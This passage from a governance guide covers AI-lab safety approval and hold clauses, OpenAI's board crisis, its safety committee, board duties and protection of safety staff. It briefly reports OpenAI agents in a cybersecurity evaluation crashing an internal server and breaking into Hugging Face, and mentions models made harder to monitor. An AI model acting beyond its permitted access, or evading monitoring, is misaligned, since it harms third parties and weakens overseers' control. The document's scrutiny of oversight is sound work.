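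The clause below would have stopped the Thursday launch, both because the model exceeded the written limit and because nobody had tested the cruder filter. The chief executive could then have asked the board to lift the hold. Its figures are starting points, and a lawyer should fit the text to the company's charter.

**Safety approval and holds**

1. **Scope.** The company needs the safety lead's written approval before it (a) starts a training run larger than any it has completed; (b) gives a new model or agent access to the internet or to live systems; or (c) gives anyone outside the company access to a new or materially changed model, including in a preview, trial or partner test. Changes that only restrict a model need no approval.
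2. **Holder.** [Name] holds this power from [date], and [name] acts as deputy. The board appoints both. No founder or product manager may hold the power.
3. **Evidence.** For a release, the product team supplies the final model and the results of every test run at least ten working days before the planned date. For other steps, it supplies the plan and a risk assessment on the same timetable.
4. **Silence.** Without approval, the step does not go ahead, and the company's systems must enforce this. If the safety lead has not answered after ten working days, the independent director decides within three more.
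5. **Triggers.** The safety lead must call a hold if a model exceeds a written limit, if a required test is missing or if nobody has tested a required safeguard. The safety lead may call a hold for any other serious concern, and may switch off a released model in an emergency.
6. **Length.** A hold lasts up to 14 days. Within one working day, the safety lead states in writing the concern, the work to do and the result that will end the hold. The independent director may extend it by up to 14 days at a time. When a hold expires, the step still needs approval under paragraph 1.
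7. **Override.** Only the board may lift a hold early or approve a step that the safety lead has refused. The majority must include the independent director. Before the vote, the chief executive answers each objection in writing, and both sides state their estimates of the cost and the risk. The step may go ahead 72 hours after the vote at the earliest.
8. **Publication.** Within 30 days of an override, the company publishes the decision, the names of those who voted for it and their reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Every year it publishes the number of requests, decisions changed after a challenge, holds and overrides.
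9. **Testing.** Twice a year, the independent director observes an unannounced practice hold and reports the result to the board.
10. **Responsibility.** Approval by the safety lead does not relieve the chief executive or the board of responsibility for the decision.
11. **Changes.** Any change that weakens this clause or raises a written limit needs the independent director's consent. It takes effect after 60 days and does not apply to a model already in testing.

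## What a board and its safety committee can change

The veto in the model clause depends on the directors, who appoint its holder and decide whether to lift a hold. The directors can also dismiss the chief executive, which no safety lead can do. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were giving up their seats.

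### Five days at OpenAI

Few boards have ever had more formal freedom to act against a founder than OpenAI's had at that time. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the non-profit's directors chose their own successors. Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company but had no vote on who ran it. OpenAI had warned its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*).

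The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. At noon on Friday 17 November, the last four told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They had not invited Brockman, the chair, whom they also removed from the board. He resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision a few minutes before the public did.

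The directors' announcement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Some of their reasons emerged later, including how little he had told them about ChatGPT's launch. Press reports also described worries that he was selling products too quickly, and a quarrel with Toner over her paper praising Anthropic's approach to safety. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. So the directors had time to prepare a case, but they presented almost none of it to the staff that weekend.

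Investors and OpenAI's senior managers began to press for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of a charity director's duties, but it gave employees no reason to stay. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

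On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new research laboratory. By Monday more than nine in ten employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to Fan and Nguyen, the letter said Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

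The directors gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of D'Angelo, the former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and Altman rejoined the board the following March.

Nobody had successfully challenged the OpenAI board's right to dismiss Sam Altman. At the trial in 2026, Musk's governance expert, David Schizer, said that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. The directors lost because the staff could leave together and Microsoft could afford to employ them all. The directors still had full formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but would soon have had very few people to exercise it over. A director considering removing a founder should ask who could quickly hire most of the staff.

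OpenAI's new directors had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company published a summary, but not a full report. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also criticised the old board for rushing, for not warning important partners and for not giving Altman a chance to respond.

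The inquiry's clients owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so its account of the directors' motives deserves some caution. Its criticism of the process is easier to accept, since events supported it. The directors began with the most drastic step available, when they could have started with an outside inquiry or a rule that no product could launch without notice to the board. Toner and McCauley drew a broader conclusion, arguing in the *Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies should not be left to govern themselves.

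### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Fried and Reiter think the trouble at OpenAI came from both its structure and how the directors used it. They study "mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Foundations also control Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, but the conflict there is much milder because the foundations need the companies' profits to pay for their good works.

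Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees want their shares to rise. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. Investors can't remove them, and nothing rewards them for pursuing the mission well. They may therefore harm both the investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

The first example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission, but kept control of operations and finance. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel.

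Unilever then faced counter-boycotts and lawsuits. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that seven American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion, and that Unilever's market value fell by $20–26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever enabled the Israeli company to sell the ice cream there permanently, against the directors' wishes. Three years later it spun off its ice cream brands. Their new owner added a nine-year term limit to Ben & Jerry's bylaws and counted past service towards it, which disqualified the chair and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. Former directors are contesting the changes in court.

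Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put the investors' whole stake at risk, yet Altman stayed and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati later founded competing labs. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because, as Fried told Gioino, trustees who know that shareholders can abolish the trust will probably back down before a conflict escalates.

The argument is a useful warning, but parts of it are weaker than they look. If WilmerHale was right about the motives of OpenAI's directors, they were not defying investors over safety. Fried and Reiter allow for this and answer that the damage was the same whatever the motive. That answer is reasonable from an investor's point of view, but the episode offers little evidence about what would happen to a board that blocked a dangerous model and could show the staff why.

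The paper also can't show what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway. The directors who lost their seats may also have achieved something, since OpenAI gave its board the power to overrule management on releases within a month of Altman's return, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). At Unilever, not all of the lost market value was due to ice cream, because investors also disliked the company's failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in January 2022.

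Two meltdowns among three companies are a small sample, and one of the two followed twenty quiet years. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) interprets the Ben & Jerry's case differently, as a lesson about a parent company that nobody could restrain.

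The Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI boards each fought over something that another party controlled in practice. Ben & Jerry's directors had authority over the mission but not over contracts, so Unilever made a different contract. OpenAI's directors had legal authority over everything but couldn't keep the staff. A narrower power can last longer if the directors control what it covers. For example, few engineers would resign because a committee wanted two more weeks of tests.

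Fried and Reiter acknowledge that shareholders' power to abolish a trust also has a drawback, because trustees who fear dismissal are more likely to do too little. Since Anthropic's listing, outside shareholders may also need the founders' support to use that power (see "Who controls the company: founders' votes, board seats and trusts").

### DeepMind's attempts at independence

An earlier attempt failed for the opposite reason. Its overseers never acquired much formal power. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman made an ethics and safety board a condition of selling their London lab, DeepMind, to Google in 2014. In 2019 the *Economist*'s sister magazine, *1843*, reported that a signed agreement would put this board in control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never published the members' names. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's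 rocket company SpaceX. Musk helped to found OpenAI later that year.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a legal structure like that of a non-profit. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, and oversight of DeepMind's ethics went to a panel made up mostly of senior Google executives. The founders had little to bargain with by then. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts.

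A smaller experiment at DeepMind worked better while it lasted. In 2016 the lab's health division appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers, who had a budget to hire their own experts and could publish their findings freely. They issued two critical and fairly detailed annual reports. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and the panel ended.

In this case the founders wanted the oversight and the owner resisted it. The founders' best chance of securing it would have been before the sale closed. A founder selling a lab today should have the contract specify who sits on the safety board, how often it meets, what it can block and who can abolish it, because a promise to create the board later is worth very little once the buyer pays the salaries.

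### How OpenAI's safety committee got its powers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also began without much independence. The board created it on 28 May 2024, shortly after the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to oversee decisions that the company's rules assigned to him.

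Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. The Decoder reported that executives would brief the committee on the safety of major models, and that the committee and the full board could together delay a release.

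The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. Special shares give the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of them in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of the remaining votes agree, but the Foundation picks the replacements.

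OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise charities in those states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the commitments they obtained in return. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, whereas they would usually balance it against shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a two-week hold, OpenAI's directors would have to count the whole $1 billion of possible harm, and could count lost sales only if they set back the mission.

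OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and the memorandum calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the risk limits in OpenAI's rules. This power goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring.

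Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything that board regularly sees and anything else it gets on safety. This right covers only information that reaches the company's directors, so if executives don't tell them about a failed test, the memorandum doesn't guarantee that Kolter will hear of it.

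Another clause, which has attracted less attention but could matter more, requires the company to give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation, which is the SSC's parent, could therefore demand ten engineers and full access to an unreleased model, and the company would have to provide them.

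### Whether the committee is independent in practice

In late 2025, Kolter said that the committee could ask for a release to wait until OpenAI had taken certain precautions, but he declined to say whether the committee had ever done so (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). In May 2026 he testified that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour.

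This is the best public evidence that anyone other than the executives has delayed a model at a leading lab. In the testimony quoted, however, Kolter did not name the models or say how long they were delayed or what changed. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays management could easily accept. Both requests came before the delay to GPT-6 Astra, so they don't establish what part the committee played in that delay.

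The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed the evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about these events before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. A committee that hears mainly about launches can miss dangers in internal testing, so it also needs prompt incident reports.

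Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to give away money. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. If he meant this literally, he thinks safety is mainly the job of the company that the Foundation oversees.

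The two boards also overlap almost completely, so when the Foundation's directors review a decision by the company's board, most of them are reviewing their own decision. Altman sits on both boards. Two directors who joined both in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. In 2025, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is a partial answer to that criticism.

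Delaware and California both required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, a condition that Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He is also a technical adviser to the US government's AI standards centre, but will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in evaluations of models.

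Christiano has warned that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). He and Kolter give the committee two members who can read the technical evidence for themselves. But if the other three members haven't changed, they all sit on the company's board as well and could outvote Christiano and Kolter.

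The arrangements are also not permanent. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if the terms got in the way of a share listing. The contract that creates the approval right is not public, and OpenAI hasn't explained what counts as a safety and security action. An investor or regulator should therefore ask for the contract and check who can amend it.

### Should the law require a safety committee?

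OpenAI has such a committee largely because it began as a charity and two states had leverage over it. Most start-ups have no such history. Fan and Nguyen propose that state company law should require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would draw on inside and outside specialists, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, could keep a list of willing candidates.

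The safety committee would follow the example of listed companies, which have separate committees of independent directors for accounts, executive pay and nominations. Fan and Nguyen concede that listed companies can afford such committees more easily than start-ups, which need nearly all their money to build AI models, but they consider the danger serious enough to justify the cost.

Founders' loss of control may be a bigger obstacle than money. Adding three independent experts to a typical five-member board, which already has one independent director, would give the independents half the votes. Founders would give up much of their control of the company, including over matters unrelated to safety. Supporters might see that as the main attraction, but it makes the proposal much harder to pass. A state that adopted it alone could also lose companies to states that didn't; xAI, for example,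 chose Nevada over Delaware.

Suitable people are also scarce, because many AI safety experts work for a lab, take grants from one or hope to join one. A list kept by the investors' own trade body would be poorly suited to finding directors who will resist investors. An audit committee relies on settled accounting standards and licensed auditors, but experts still disagree about what counts as a dangerous test result. The proposed committee could recommend measures to the board but couldn't stop a release, so at a lab where the founder controls the board, every recommendation could be rejected.

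A lighter rule would avoid some of these problems. The federal regulation that Fan and Nguyen cite mostly makes companies disclose whether they have the three committees and whether the members are independent; stock exchange rules and other laws do more to require the committees and their independence. A state could likewise require any lab training models above a certain size to disclose who on its board oversees safety, what that person can block and who can remove them. Preparing the disclosure would take a lab of sixty people an afternoon.

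### Directors' duty to monitor

Delaware law already requires directors to pay some attention to safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, after its products gave customers listeria and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming test results for years, but the directors had not been told.

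The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for the board to monitor the risks most central to the business. For a company that makes only ice cream, food safety was plainly one of those risks.

A Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had relied on whatever management chose to tell them. They also alleged that the board had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with relevant safety experience.

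This could plausibly apply to a company whose only product is an AI model. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, argues that verdicts over harmful products will make consumer safety one of the risks that boards must monitor. It cites a Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for addictive designs that had harmed a teenager. It also cites the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor. No Delaware court has yet ruled on this theory in a case against an AI lab's directors.

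The duty is weaker than these cases suggest. In the presentation's words, the law "requires attention without specifying conclusions". Shareholders have to show bad faith, such as making no effort to monitor a risk or knowingly ignoring warnings. A board that reads a safety report every month and then makes a terrible decision will probably avoid liability.

When shareholders sue directors for failing to oversee safety, they sue on the company's behalf, usually after the harm, and any damages go to the company. The families of passengers killed in the 737 MAX crashes had to sue separately. At a private lab, the only people entitled to bring a shareholder suit may be the founders, their employees and investors who approved of moving fast.

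Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety regulations. Delaware judges have been more reluctant to blame directors for risks that no law requires a company to control. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company through which hackers had reached thousands of customers, partly because the shareholders hadn't shown that the company had broken any law. AI labs have had few binding safety rules, though that is starting to change (see "What laws and outside auditors require").

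For a small board, the duty's main value is practical. Directors who put safety on every agenda and record their questions in the minutes protect themselves with little effort and also learn more.

### A checklist for a small board

The hypothetical 60-person lab has a typical board of two founders, two investors and one independent director. It can't recruit three expert directors, but it can form a safety committee of the independent director and one investor, advised by a paid outside specialist. The directors should check five things before relying on this committee.

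1. **Independence.** The founders can't remove the independent director on their own, and that director has no other income from the lab, its customers or its investors. The charter protects the committee's existence and membership. Otherwise the founders and one investor could dissolve it by an ordinary vote, or change the bylaws as Ben & Jerry's owner did.
2. **Expertise.** At least one member or adviser can read raw test results. A quick way to find out is to ask them to explain the worst result from the last release without the safety lead's help.
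3. **Direct information.** The safety lead sends each report to the committee and the chief executive at the same time. The committee hears of serious incidents within 24 hours, including those in internal testing, and sees a list of planned launches every month. It meets the safety lead every quarter with no other executive in the room.
4. **Its own advisers.** The committee has a fixed sum, perhaps $150,000 a year, to spend on a lawyer or an outside tester without asking management. That is less than 0.4% of what the lab spends.
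5. **Power between meetings.** The committee can order a hold by itself, and the independent director can call a board meeting at 24 hours' notice.

The last item needs careful drafting because a Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents. A founder on the board could therefore block an urgent decision by not signing. A committee needs consent only from all its own members, so a committee of two non-founders can stop a launch by email at short notice.

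The committee should also prepare for a conflict with the chief executive that goes beyond one release. It can keep dated notes of what the chief executive told the board, and agree in advance who would run the lab for a month if the chief executive had to step aside. Before recommending dismissal, it should put the complaints to the chief executive and hear the reply. It should also be ready to tell staff and the main investors the reasons on the day of the dismissal. OpenAI's directors had done little of this when they fired Sam Altman by video call.

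## Protecting the people who say no

Under the model clause, the board of the invented lab appoints the safety lead, who can hold a launch for two weeks. But the clause doesn't specify who can dismiss the safety lead. The chief executive could fire the safety lead during a hold, wait for the hold to expire and then ask the deputy, who now has the safety lead's power, to approve the launch. The deputy would know that the last person who said no was fired. If the deputy gives in, the launch goes ahead without an override, a board vote or anything to publish.

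### Dismissal, reassignment and isolation

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A dismissal is at least visible, so the directors will probably hear of it, and the safety lead can hire a lawyer.

Moving the safety lead to another job attracts less attention, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it is a punishment. When OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of its Preparedness team in July 2024, it told staff that he would take a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning, The Information reported. A person who saw the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. No public evidence suggests that Mądry tried to stop a launch or that OpenAI moved him for resisting one. Reasoning soon became central to the company's models, so the new job may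 have been as important as OpenAI said. Even so, OpenAI could replace the executive in charge of judging catastrophic risk without giving a reason that outsiders could check.

A founder can also leave the safety lead in the job but make it impossible to do. For example, two of the four safety staff move to other work "for the quarter", and the product team stops inviting the safety lead to planning meetings, so the lead still has a veto but no longer knows when to use it.

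Fear of losing their job can discourage a safety lead from using a veto even if no one has threatened them. Suppose the safety lead has $900,000 of unvested shares, which employees ordinarily forfeit if they leave, and believes that calling a hold would raise the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points. Calling the hold then means an expected loss of $180,000, not counting salary or reputation. In the earlier example, a hold that cut the risk by one percentage point prevented $10 million of expected harm, but almost none of that benefit goes to the person who calls it. Some people would call the hold anyway, but a lab that relies on this has to hire someone unusually brave and hope their circumstances don't change.

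### What the safety lead's contract should say

The most useful protection is a rule that nobody can remove the safety lead without a board vote that includes the independent director. The rule should cover quieter ways of sidelining the safety lead as well as dismissal. A small lab could copy the definition of retaliation in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which includes demotion, reduced responsibilities and a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. The founders should put the rule in the charter or an investment agreement. If it appears only in the employment contract, the board can ordinarily dismiss the safety lead anyway. The safety lead can then sue for money but probably won't get the job back.

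Founders may object that this also protects bad safety leads. It does to some extent, so the contract should let the chief executive immediately suspend a safety lead, on full pay, over suspected misconduct such as harassment or selling secrets. The deputy takes over, existing holds stay in force, and the independent director sees the evidence within ten working days. The board can still remove a safety lead for poor performance if one person who doesn't work for the founder agrees.

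A fixed term of three years would also help. Renewable one-year terms, like those of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's trustees, give people a yearly reason not to annoy whoever reappoints them. A single long term removes that reason, but a start-up can't know what kind of safety lead it will need in five years. The board should decide on renewal at least six months before the term ends, and never during a hold.

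For daily work, the safety lead can report to the chief executive, but never to the head of product. The independent director should set the safety lead's pay and write the annual appraisal. Bonuses shouldn't depend on launch dates, sales or user numbers. A successful launch still raises the value of the safety lead's shares, so the lab could pay more in cash and less in shares. It could also bar the safety lead from selling some of the shares until two years after a release, when many of the problems will have appeared.

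If the board removes the safety lead without proven misconduct, the unvested shares should keep vesting until the end of the term. Releasing them all at once would give an unhappy safety lead a reason to provoke a dismissal. The promise costs the lab at most $900,000 in this case, and nothing if the board keeps the safety lead.

The contract also needs to state that sending a document to a director is never a breach of confidentiality. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent some directors a memo about weak security after a serious incident. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he later said that the human resources department gave him an official warning for sending it. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired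 for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner believed that the memo had contributed to his dismissal, but an OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised had not led to it. Whichever account is correct, an employee who hears his will hesitate to write to the board.

### Shares that a company could take back

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned and were supposed to own. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he thought it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

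Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because a chief executive can sign documents without reading every clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

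The threat could have worked well regardless of what Altman knew, and OpenAI apparently never had to carry it out. For an employee whose shares made up most of their savings, the possibility of losing those shares was enough, and the secrecy clause stopped them from warning the next person to leave.

Whistleblowers soon took the dispute to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, complaining about what they called "illegally restrictive" secrecy agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that August, worried that the agreements might be stopping employees from talking to regulators. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman, asking about protections for whistleblowers and saying they wanted to understand whether the federal government needed to intervene.

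Anthropic now promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy that no agreement with staff will stop them from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that a non-disparagement clause exists. A young lab can make the same promise in one sentence. It should add that former employees may sell their vested shares on the same terms as current staff. Otherwise a private lab could let a critic keep every share but exclude that person from share sales, perhaps for years.

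### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Wang co-led the programme preparing written arguments that models are safe. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable.

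OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was or which policy each person had broken.

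The day before, the three had published a letter to the SSC, the board's safety committee, and two other oversight groups. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each gives a different account:

- **Korbak** tried to follow the policies as they stood during the Hugging Face investigation, when the company was still writing some of them. He said separately that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but had given no details.
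- **Balesni** needed to talk to outsiders because he was seeking commitments from several companies. He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work.
- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

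The three also denied leaking to The Information for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a board memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time. Both could be partly right, since somebody can act in good faith and still break a rule. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to guard its secrets, and employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals, so its silence about the details isn't evidence that it lacks them. The researchers have an interest in how people see their conduct, but their letter includes claims that someone with access to the records could check, such as Wang's request to the IT department and Balesni's messages to his managers. Neither side has published those records, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

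Wang's account has little in common with the other two, so a single statement about all three makes it harder to judge whether each dismissal was proportionate. An independent director could have reviewed the three files separately before OpenAI acted.

The letter gives no sign that any of the three held a veto or lost their job for opposing a particular launch. But Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests. The more general worry in the letter is that former colleagues no longer know what they may say to outside experts. If the researchers are right that OpenAI treated conduct that was normal last month as grounds for dismissal, the next employee assigned to help METR will probably consult a lawyer first and answer fewer questions. That could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss all three.

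They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access, to avoid making models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for working with outside groups. The last request would be easy for any lab to meet. Before an outside review begins, the lab can list what its staff may share and with whom, and name someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day. The lab should not dismiss an employee for following that person's answer.

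David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the same week. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who sprinted from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection keep one human error from causing a disaster.

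OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. That week OpenAI shelved a planned launch of Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests, so it was still willing to stop some launches. Like Jan Leike's in 2024, Robinson's resignation drew attention to the problem but also removed a critic from the company. A director should hold a private exit interview with every safety employee who leaves, rather than wait for them to publish their concerns.

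### Who receives a report and who can act on it

Most people who object to a launch are not the safety lead and have no veto. They need someone to report to who has the power to act on their objections.

At OpenAI, employees can raise a safety concern in ordinary discussions or take it to the Compliance team, which also runs an anonymous hotline. Compliance consults subject experts. It may then conclude that the right people have already considered the question, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The aim is to check that suitable decision-makers have enough information, and a report can achieve that without changing anything.

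OpenAI handles misconduct more firmly than general safety concerns, which get only a review. In a misconduct case, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether someone broke a rule, then reports to the appropriate manager, who helps settle the outcome. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two working days and normally gives an update within 30. Misconduct includes intentional violations of OpenAI's own safety policies, so an employee with evidence that a manager deliberately skipped a required test should say "intentional violation" in the report.

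Anthropic updated its policy on noncompliance and retaliation in February 2026 and published it in March. Staff can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously or not, and can now make informal inquiries first. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct what it finds and protect the person who reported it.

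| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What a report can cover | Any good-faith safety concern, or misconduct | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives it | Compliance, or a manager | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
| Who can act | Compliance can escalate; leaders decide | The company's executives investigate and correct |
| When directors hear | If Compliance escalates | Every quarter; promptly if a proven breach poses a material safety risk |
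| If it concerns a top executive | No separate route | A director also receives it if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer |

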